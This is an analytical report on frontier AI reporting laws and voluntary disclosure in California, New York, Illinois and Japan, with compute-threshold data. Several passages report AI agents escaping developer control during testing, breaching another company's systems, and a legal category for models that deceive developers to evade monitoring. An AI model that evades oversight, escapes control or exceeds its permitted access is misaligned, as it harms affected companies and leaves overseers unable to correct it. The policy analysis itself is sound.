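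1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

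The breach injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars of damage, so it does not fit the first three categories. LawAI, a legal research group, thought the breach might meet parts of the fourth category but was far less sure that it met the whole definition. The agents had been taking a hacking test, not one designed to provoke deception. But meeting the definition would still require showing that they deceived OpenAI in particular, and that their conduct pointed to a higher risk of mass casualties or enormous damage.

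LawAI also called the threshold exceptionally high for a basic and cheap reporting requirement. This criticism is strong, because a state that wants to prevent disasters needs to hear about near misses, and a short report costs a company very little. High thresholds make more sense for expensive duties, as Heim and Koessler proposed for compute. California set a high threshold for a duty that could have been much broader.

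*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked for a stronger version in August. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another company's security and expose its confidential information. It would also require better protection against models that get around a developer's internal security. Monitoring matters because the 15-day reporting period begins only when a developer discovers an incident, and Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

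In September, lawmakers from the three states also asked the leading AI companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, joined the request, so he saw a use for voluntary commitments alongside his mandatory law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies.

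The older laws let him sue without showing a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it, and he can ask the court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits. But the penalties he seeks are much smaller, at $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A single fine under SB 53 can reach $1 million.

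Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the company's own count of incidents, not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. Under SB 53, a loss of control is reportable in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report any of these incidents. The state obtained the number through an investigation that began after the attack became public.

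In that investigation, according to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

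### New York's shorter deadline and new office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amended law defines large developers by revenue instead of compute. Compute still determines which models count as frontier models.

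The most obvious remaining difference is the deadline for reporting an incident, which is 72 hours after discovery in New York and 15 days in California. The shorter deadline will help only with incidents that New York's law covers, however, and the state aligned some of its key definitions with California's.

New York also requires developers to register with the state. Registration gives officials a list of the companies they supervise, which California lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and Pozza and colleagues report that the office can make rules. Depending on how far that power extends, the office may be able, without new legislation, to specify in more detail what companies must disclose.

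### Illinois and independent audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows the Californian and New York laws, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The main addition is outside auditing. From 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. They must also publish the audit reports, with redactions, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats.

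Cooley (2026), another law firm, says this moves companies from documenting how they manage risk to demonstrating that their procedures work as intended. It would supply the verification that both SB 53 and the Hiroshima framework lack. It also goes further than the White House accord of September 2026, under which auditors report only to a company's own directors.

A compliance audit has a narrower purpose than a safety evaluation. If a company sets lax standards and follows them, an auditor could find that it has complied with the law. Much will depend on how closely auditors can examine models and test results, which nobody will be able to judge from published audits before 2028.

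Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for such large companies and much lower than the EU's maximum fines. The publicity from a critical audit might be a stronger deterrent.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. It relied on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The administration's longer-term goal is a federal law that would replace state rules with a single set, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* explains. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the threat to state laws depends on what courts and Congress do.

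States kept legislating after the order. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days later, and Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 the following summer. California's SB 53 was still in force in November 2026, when Ziosi and colleagues published advice on implementing it.

California's legislators wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The state's Office of Emergency Services can also let developers follow a federal standard for incident reports instead of the state's, if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the federal standard and then breaks it also violates SB 53.

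## Japan's reliance on voluntary reporting, and why firms report without a duty

California's legislators passed SB 53 partly because they considered voluntary reporting too uneven to rely on. Japan's parliament also passed an AI law in 2025, but took nearly the opposite view. Japanese developers have no duty to notify the government about a model, however large, and ministries encourage them to report through the Hiroshima framework. Japan probably comes closest of any country to using voluntary reporting in place of notification.

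### The AI Promotion Act

The law, which lawyers usually call the AI Promotion Act, took partial effect on 4 June 2025 and full effect on 1 September, according to the OECD. The English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), defines AI to cover practically any technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference or judgement. The Act has no compute threshold, so a company that trains a model with 10^26 FLOP has the same responsibilities as a shop that uses a chatbot.

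Article 7 requires businesses to cooperate with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act. They should also try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. In an official outline on the Japanese Law Translation website, the government says one of its aims is to make Japan the "friendliest country to develop and utilize AI".

Lawyers differ slightly on whether the duty to cooperate is binding. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) calls the responsibilities non-binding. Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, a legal guide, treats them as obligations that a company can violate. According to the guide, the government may respond to a violation by giving the company guidance and advice and by publishing information about the matter. The difference has little practical effect because the Act has no penalties.

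Article 16 tells the government to follow trends in AI, analyse cases in which misuse has infringed people's rights, and advise companies based on what it learns. This power mostly covers harm that has already happened. The Act also created an AI headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, which may ask outsiders for help when it finds this "particularly necessary". A company that refuses does not risk a fine, unlike one that ignores the European Commission.

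If a Japanese company started a very large training run, the Act would not ensure that officials heard about it. They might learn of it from the company or from the press. A Hiroshima report could arrive up to a year later and need not mention the model. This approach could change, since the government must review the Act in light of international trends.

### How ministries promote the framework

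The Act does not mention the Hiroshima framework. Article 13 requires the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms, and the AI headquarters issued them in December 2025, according to the legal publication Law.asia. The clearest link to the framework is in version 1.1 of the government's AI Guidelines for Business, from March 2025. There, the government expects advanced AI developers that follow the G7's Code of Conduct to take part in the reporting framework, according to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2025). The communications and economy ministries issued a revised edition, *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), the following March.

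The guidelines are voluntary, so a developer that ignores this expectation breaks no law. Officials might argue that the duty to cooperate in Article 7 extends to government guidelines, and advise a developer to report, but they could not compel it to do so.

The government puts most of its effort into persuading companies to report. On its web page *Reporting Framework*, the communications ministry promotes the benefits that participants say they gained inside their companies. Researchers at the University of Tokyo have written a handbook on transparency reports, and the University of Tokyo (2026) describes a November 2025 event that introduced companies to the handbook. The university noted that Japan had more participating companies than any other country.

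Japan later lost its lead on the OECD's register. Japanese organisations filed 9 of the 25 reports in 2025 (36%). By 30 November 2026, they had filed 8 of the 35 reports under version 2.0 (23%), while French organisations had filed 10. Six of the nine Japanese organisations from the first round had returned, and two new ones had joined.

Japan's share fell mainly because companies from other countries joined. But the Japanese return rate of 67% is barely higher than the 63% for all other countries (10 of 16). These numbers are too small to rule out some effect of official encouragement. Still, the effect seems much weaker than that of a duty, since a third of the Japanese companies that had already reported once did not report again on time.

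### What companies told researchers in Tokyo

The best evidence on why companies report comes from *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), which draws on interviews with people from 11 of the first 19 participating organisations, usually the people who had drafted the reports. Seven of the companies were Japanese, and the others were Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The interviews lasted 30 to 45 minutes, and interviewees spoke as individuals with a promise of anonymity. The eight organisations not interviewed included a school and a small consultancy, so the findings mainly describe large companies.

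The interviewees had five audiences in mind:

- International bodies such as the G7 and the OECD. These companies wanted to show that they followed emerging global norms.
- Governments and regulators. Companies hoped to earn their trust and influence future rules.
- Business clients and technical partners, who use such information to choose suppliers. Reports for them tended to be more technical.
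- The general public, including shareholders and students looking for jobs.
- The company's own employees.

How far readers can rely on a report depends partly on its intended audience. A supplier reporting to business clients has a reason to be specific, because they can ask follow-up questions and switch suppliers if the answers are poor. But if a company reports in order to influence regulation, it will want to look responsible whether or not it is.

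Many interviewees valued how the questionnaire made departments work together, which fits what participants had told the OECD. But coordinating them was also a large part of the work. Some companies could mostly reorganise material they had already published, while others had to gather new information. Several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments whose help they needed. The first deadline also fell close to the end of the Japanese financial year in March.

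Another motive is to avoid filling in several different forms. Some interviewees hoped that the framework would become compatible enough with national laws to reduce their reporting work. Paula Goldman, an executive at Salesforce, complained about conflicting national definitions of risk and transparency in an article on the OECD's website, *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* (2026). Salesforce helped to develop version 2.0, so she is not a neutral judge of it, but the motive is plausible for a company that sells software worldwide.

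On 3 June 2025 Ema and colleagues met most of the interviewees again, together with officials and academics, and showed them draft evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly. The researchers agreed with them, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being useful once people aim at it. They feared that some companies would write their reports to score well and that others would choose not to report. In their view, a company deserves credit for the act of reporting, and any audits should take place outside the framework.

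*Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a set of slides from that July, described a narrower objection that many companies shared, to rankings that ignore differences between business models. This objection is easier to accept, since a telephone company and a developer of frontier models should not be ranked on the same scale. But it is no reason to avoid comparing OpenAI with Google, and such comparisons matter most to a government worried about the largest models.

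### Why silence can look like bad news

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of a well-known economic argument that companies will disclose even without a duty. In their models, a seller knows how good its product is and buyers do not. The seller may keep quiet but cannot lie, for example because buyers would find out and could sue. Sellers with good products then have a reason to reveal their quality, and buyers begin to suspect those that say nothing.

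Suppose four AI companies' safety practices score 90, 60, 30 and 0. Readers know the scores but not which company has which, and each company benefits in proportion to the score readers believe it has. If all four stay silent, readers assume the average, 45, for each. The companies at 90 and 60 can both do better by reporting. Once they have reported, readers assume 15 for each of the other two, so the company at 30 reports as well. Only the company at 0 is then still silent, so readers can infer its score.

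But reporting takes staff time and legal review, and it exposes a company to criticism. Suppose that together these are equivalent to losing 20 points. The company at 90 still reports, because 70 is better than 45. Readers then assume an average of 30 for the other three, so the company at 60 reports and ends up with 40. For the last two, readers assume 15. The company at 30 would end up with 10 if it reported, which is less than 15, so it stays silent.

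| Company's true score | If reporting is free | If reporting costs 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Reports, ends with 90 | Reports, ends with 70 |
| 60 | Reports, ends with 60 | Reports, ends with 40 |
| 30 | Reports, ends with 30 | Silent, ends with 15 |
| 0 | Silent, ends with 0 | Silent, ends with 15 |

The cost thus helps the worst company, which can now hide behind a better one.

Applying this argument to the Hiroshima framework is an extrapolation, not a published finding. Neither Ema and colleagues nor Bogen and colleagues use it in their studies of the framework. The framework also meets the argument's conditions only in part.

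### Where the argument breaks down

The most important condition is that companies cannot lie. The OECD does not verify reports, so the company at 0 could file a report that makes it look like a 90. If all four companies filed such reports, a sensible reader would assume 45 for each, just as if nobody had reported.

Lying does carry some risk, because an employee might expose a false claim or a court might punish it. Ema and colleagues want journalists, academics and civil society to detect deceptive reports, and government agencies and courts to deal with them. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is an example of public claims leading to a court case. The risks are greatest for claims that outsiders can check, such as whether a company published test results with a new model, and much smaller for a claim that the safety team can overrule the sales department. The economic argument is therefore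 a good reason to expect honest answers about published documents, but not about internal decisions.

In Milgrom's version, vagueness gains the seller nothing because buyers assume the worst that a vague statement allows. For this to hold for the Hiroshima reports, readers would have to assume that a company that mentions red-teaming but gives no results had bad results. Few people read that way, and most of the first reports were vague, so a vague one hardly stood out.

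Readers must also know that the company could have reported. The Brookings survey suggests that many people in the field know little about the framework. Suppose that half of the readers in the example have never heard of it and assume 45 points for every company, whatever it does. A report then improves a company's standing with only the other half, but still costs 20 points. If the company at 90 reports, the company at 60 would gain only 15 points by reporting too, which is less than the cost, so only the best company reports.

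Finally, companies often have innocent reasons for not reporting. They may be based in an ineligible country or lack the staff to write a report. Bogen and colleagues found that some specialised firms thought the framework was mainly for developers of foundation models. Readers therefore can't conclude much when a small company doesn't report.

These explanations are weaker for organisations that helped to design the questionnaire. The 17 that Ema and colleagues list include a German research centre, a French testing laboratory and a nonprofit, which may have had little to report. But they also include Meta, Mistral and Databricks, none of which had reported by 30 November 2026, though Mistral has pledged to. Meta knows the framework, is eligible and trains large models, so outsiders have about as much reason to treat its silence as bad news as they could have for any firm, but that has not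 been enough to make it report.

### The White House commitments of 2023

An earlier set of promises is a rough test of what companies do when nobody checks. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept them.

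They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they searched for material the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every combination and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company received a point only if its public documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

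The average company scored 53%. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%, though Apple had been a signatory for only about five months. The averages for the eight commitments differed widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and the origin of content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
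| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The watermarking score is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight that did still averaged 84%. The last figure is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues give it as 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which they list among the companies with no points but give full marks in their table.

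All 16 companies had published what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. The other 14 had also promised to share such information, which makes this the most relevant result for a comparison with notification.

A company could have kept all its voluntary commitments and still told officials nothing before releasing a model. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) reviewed several voluntary frameworks, including the White House commitments and the G7's Code. All called for companies to share information about dangerous capabilities, but none required them to do so before deployment.

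A company with a low score may still have kept its word. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof, and some had good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on model weights, so companies could publish something without revealing too much. More of them would probably have published if readers had treated silence as a bad sign.

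A high score does not show that the commitments worked. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies, but the members may have had better practices before they made the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, partly to show what had changed as a result.

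They also recommended making the commitments more precise, varying them by company role, and giving the public a way to verify what companies had done. The Hiroshima framework still lacks such verification.

### Rewards and polished reports

Several proposals would give companies more reason to report. Besides an advantage in contracts and funding, Bogen and colleagues suggest that civil society groups could recognise companies that report well. Ema and colleagues proposed a yearly summit in Hiroshima and a logo for participants, similar to the label the OECD now gives them. They also wanted to interest institutional investors, and one of their interviewees thought investor interest could strongly motivate companies.

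Public procurement is probably the most practical of these ideas, and Japan could try it easily. The Digital Agency's May 2025 guidelines include a check sheet for ministries to evaluate AI suppliers on governance, data handling, output quality and risk management, according to Law.asia. A Hiroshima report covers many of the same topics, so ministries could accept one as part of a supplier's evidence.

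In the example with a cost of 20 points, a fairly small reward would be enough to make the company at 30 report. It stayed silent because a report would have left it with 10 points instead of 15, so a procurement advantage worth six points would make reporting the better choice. But the company at 0 could earn the same six points with a well-written report, and would also gain an undeserved reputation.

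The main objection to rewarding reports that nobody checks is that it gives companies more reason to polish them. A government contract would be a much stronger incentive to do so than a place on an OECD web page, and Bogen and colleagues already found that some smaller developers mixed substance with promotion and used their reports to gain visibility. They warned that people may come to see the reports as public relations if they don't know how companies carry out the practices described.

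Buyers could reduce the problem by rewarding only claims backed by evidence. Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report against an existing catalogue of controls, such as the 72 practices in a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so that readers can compare their reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who favour outside audits and verification because of the weaknesses of voluntary self-governance.

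Audits cost money, though, and fewer companies report voluntarily when reporting costs more. If an audit raised the cost in the example from 20 points to 40, the company at 60 would also stay silent, leaving only the company at 90 to report. A procurement advantage of more than 10 points would persuade the company at 60 to report again, but a developer with little government business could still ignore it.

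## Which developers each arrangement reaches

Meta and most other developers of the largest models have never filed a Hiroshima report, and most organisations that have filed have no model of that size. These findings come from comparing the OECD's register with public estimates of training compute.

### Fifteen developers compared

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list ends in mid-2025, so it omits more than a year of new models. In the table below, "no known model" means only that the list has no model from that developer above the threshold. Everything in the last three columns is an estimate or is based on one.

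| Developer | Hiroshima report in 2025 | Hiroshima report in 2026 (to 30 November) | Largest released model with an estimate, in FLOP | Above 10^25 (EU) | Above 10^26 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes | Disputed |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes | Possibly |
| Google | Yes | Yes, very probably | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No known model |
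| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | None listed | No known model | No known model |
| Amazon | Yes | No, but pledged | None listed | No known model | No known model |
| Cohere | No | Yes | None listed | No known model | No known model |
| Meta | No | No | Llama 3.1 405B, 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No known model |
| xAI | No | No | Grok-3, 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral | No | No, but pledged | Mistral Large 2, 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No known model |
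| Nvidia | No | No | Nemotron-4 340B, 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No known model |
| ByteDance | Ineligible | Ineligible | Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10^25 | Yes | No known model |
| Z.ai | Ineligible | Ineligible | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No known model |
| Huawei | Ineligible | Ineligible | Pangu Ultra, 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No known model |
| Alibaba | Ineligible | Ineligible | None listed | No known model | No known model |
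| DeepSeek | Ineligible | Ineligible | None listed | No known model | No known model |

The unnamed American entry on the OECD's register is probably Google's 2026 report. The unnamed entry from 2025 has the same date, 18 April, as Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The pledge list of May 2026 also has a gap between Fujitsu and H Company, where Google would come alphabetically. This does not prove that Google filed in 2026, but another American organisation's name is unlikely to have gone missing in the same way.

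The five Chinese companies cannot report from China, which meets none of the OECD's eligibility conditions. A subsidiary in France or Japan might qualify, because eligibility depends on where the reporting organisation is based. The rule excludes some important developers. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model for cyber capabilities in October 2026, when open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months.

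The EU's duty applies to any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. Kumar and Manning (2025) point out in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that the EU would not regulate a model that its developer trained and offered only in China, even if the model exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch AI labels only nine of its 33 entries as high-precision. Most of those nine rely on published parameter counts and training data sizes. Where developers disclosed too little, Epoch AI often estimated a model's compute from its test scores. For each test, it used a curve relating compute to score, fitted to models whose compute it knew.

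To check the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each one's compute from the rest. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, below the EU threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, above it. Epoch AI also names 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be.

Errors of this size hardly matter for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have eight, six and five models on the list, but they could matter for Mistral, which has two. If the estimate for Mistral Large 2 were too high by a factor of 2.2, the true figure would be about 9.5 × 10^24, and Mistral might have had no model above the threshold in mid-2025.

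It is less clear which models exceed California's threshold. Epoch AI is confident in its estimate for Grok-3, but calls its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative and thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts placed recent models from OpenAI and xAI above the threshold, but Epoch AI's highest figure for OpenAI is below it. A Brookings explainer said that no current model met the threshold, yet estimated that the law covered five to eight companies, including Meta and Microsoft. Both claims could be true only if those companies were already training larger models. A government that receives notifications does not have to rely on such estimates.

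### Who reports and who does not

Twelve developers have a model on Epoch AI's list: the ten marked "yes" in the EU column, plus Aramco and the start-up Inflection. Three of them (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) filed Hiroshima reports in 2025, and the same three did in 2026.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Developers above 10^25 FLOP that filed | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| The same, without the three Chinese companies | 3 of 9 (33%) |
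| Models above 10^25 FLOP whose developer filed | 19 of 33 (58%) |
| Reporters in either year with no known model above 10^25 FLOP | 41 of 44 (93%) |
| Reporters under version 2.0 with no such model | 32 of 35 (91%) |

The framework reaches a larger share of models than of developers, because the three companies that report have released many of the largest models. The register therefore has reports from the developers of more than half of the models on the list, but those reports don't have to mention any of the models.

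Microsoft, Amazon and Cohere may well have passed 10^25 FLOP since mid-2025, which would change the shares somewhat. If all three have, 6 of 15 developers above the threshold would have reported at least once (40%), and 38 of the 44 reporters would still have no model above it (86%). The 40% would be lower if any other developers have crossed the threshold without reporting.

The companies that report also tend to be those that outsiders already consider more careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) had seven experts grade nine AI companies on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The top three, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had all reported, and they averaged 2.3. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which were eligible to report but had not, averaged 0.8. Hiroshima reporting is one of the index's 37 indicators, but a single indicator is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The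 experts also relied partly on a survey that xAI and Mistral did not answer, so the grades partly measure openness. Even so, a government that relied on the Hiroshima framework would get the least information from the companies that most warrant concern.

A legal duty does not get every developer to disclose information either. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL, a Dublin research group, looked for the training-content summaries that the EU requires from providers of general-purpose models. It found 39 and judged that another 20 models should have had one, which suggests that about two-thirds complied. Any company can see whether its competitors have published a summary, so this duty should be among the easier ones to enforce. Outsiders cannot count notifications in the same way, because the Commission keeps them confidential.

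### Strong models below the threshold

A large part of Hooker's 2024 critique concerned dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold. She considered fixed thresholds shortsighted because "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

One cause is that developers keep learning to train better models with the same compute. Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with 40% of the compute used for GPT-4. On Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Yet Inflection-2.5 outperformed its predecessor, Inflection-2, which took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI still listed the newer model at 1.0 × 10^25, assuming that a better model had used at least as much compute. That may be a sensible guess about one model, but it excludes the possibility that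 worried Hooker, which is that a better model can use less compute.

Conversely, a very large model may be not much better than smaller ones. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any previous model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its competitors' more efficient methods.

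Users can also make a finished model more capable by giving it more computing time. Suppose a model breaks into a computer system in one attempt out of five. If an attacker runs it ten times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, though the model's training compute hasn't changed. California counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, which covers some of the training that teaches a model to reason for longer, but neither California nor the EU counts the computing that users use afterwards.

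*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that extra computing during use could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it. Adding users' computing to the total would not be a simple remedy, because the same model would then be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The paper suggests combining a threshold of 10^26 with a smaller one for some systems. It also says the problem is limited because the benefit of extra computing tends to level off, so a model as capable as GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase.

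In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". For example, a student with 30 billion parameters might be trained on 10 trillion tokens, including 2 trillion generated by a teacher with 400 billion parameters. Training the student would take 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and generating the teacher's tokens would take 1.6 × 10^24. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the total of 3.4 × 10^24 is still only about a third of its threshold. Training the teacher on 15 trillion tokens would have taken 3.6 × 10^25, more than ten times as much. Even if the student came close to the teacher in some dangerous skill, its developer would not have to notify anyone on the basis of compute.

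Such a gap is less serious when the developer has other models above the threshold, because the regulator already knows the company and can ask about its smaller models.

### A growing number of models above a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Kumar and Manning forecast how many in April 2025. They projected that the computing available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 40% of it would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They then divided this compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. After 1,000 runs with varying assumptions, they obtained these totals, with 90% intervals in brackets:

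| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the 90% interval. This is a weak test because they had used data from those years to build the method. Their prediction for the end of 2024 is a better test because they had not fitted the method to that year's data. They predicted 23 AI models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had set the size of that year's largest model to match the real one.

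The projections that Crowell & Moring cited, of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, are the middle estimates in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Epoch AI expected about 10 models by 2027 and 61 by 2030 if investment stalled, and about 80 and 528 if it boomed and spread to more developers. The middle estimate for 2027 is close to Kumar and Manning's, but both forecasts extrapolate from the same Epoch AI database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they used separate data. Both also cover mainly well-known models and may miss others.

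If Kumar and Manning's middle forecast for 2026 is about right, 77 models are now above the EU threshold, far more than the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues wanted it to cover. Many of the 77 are far from the most advanced. GPT-4, released in March 2023, will always be above 10^25 FLOP, however ordinary its abilities become. Three of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list (Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3) generate video, and their risks differ from those of a model that can write attack software.

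These false alarms impose a greater burden in the EU than under a duty only to notify, because the EU threshold also triggers the duty to evaluate the model. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models could pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

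### Ways to repair a compute threshold

Raising the compute threshold would exclude many ordinary models, but it would also miss more of the efficient ones. Lowering it would cover more of both. No single threshold can fix both problems, so most proposals change what the threshold measures or add another test.

Kumar and Manning considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. In their middle forecast, a threshold set at one-tenth of that run's compute would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, close to the number Erben and colleagues had in mind. With Grok-3 as the largest model, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which would exclude GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, both at about 3.8 × 10^25.

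A developer cannot calculate a moving threshold without knowing the size of a competitor's largest training run, which may be secret, so a government would have to announce the figure at regular intervals. Kumar and Manning give the example of setting it for three months at a time. They also note that the choice between a moving and a fixed threshold depends on whether risk comes from a model's absolute size or its size relative to the leading models. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when another company trains a larger one.

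Heim and Koessler see more promise in "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of computing for improvements in method. If developers now get three times as much out of each operation as they did when the threshold was set, a run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 1.2 × 10^25 and exceed the EU threshold. This would deal directly with the problem of efficient models. A company can count its own operations without knowing how much methods have improved, but to adjust that count, regulators would have to measure the improvement, and developers keep many of their methods secret.

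Heim and Koessler reply to critics that compute thresholds are one tool among many. They call the debate over whether capability thresholds are better "misguided", because regulators can use both. When a compute threshold misses a model, however, a capability test helps only if someone thinks to run it.

### What each design catches

A compute threshold can reach a developer that does not want to report. xAI is the clearest example. It trained the largest model on Epoch AI's list, received an F in the safety index, and did not file a Hiroshima report in either round. The EU's notification duty applies whether or not a developer is willing, though it relies on the developer to be honest about compute. It also covers Z.ai or ByteDance if they offer a large enough model in Europe.

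The Hiroshima framework reaches organisations that no plausible compute threshold would cover. Those reporting in 2026 include RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris, and Jus Mundi, a French legal research company. Such organisations decide which data and tools an AI system can use, and the developer of the underlying model may know nothing about those decisions. A developer that notified a government of the model's training compute would not reveal them.

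Small firms can report too, but few did at first. Of the 24 organisations in the study by Bogen and colleagues, 18 were large, three were medium-sized and three had fewer than ten employees. Several of the organisations that first reported under version 2.0 appear to be small.

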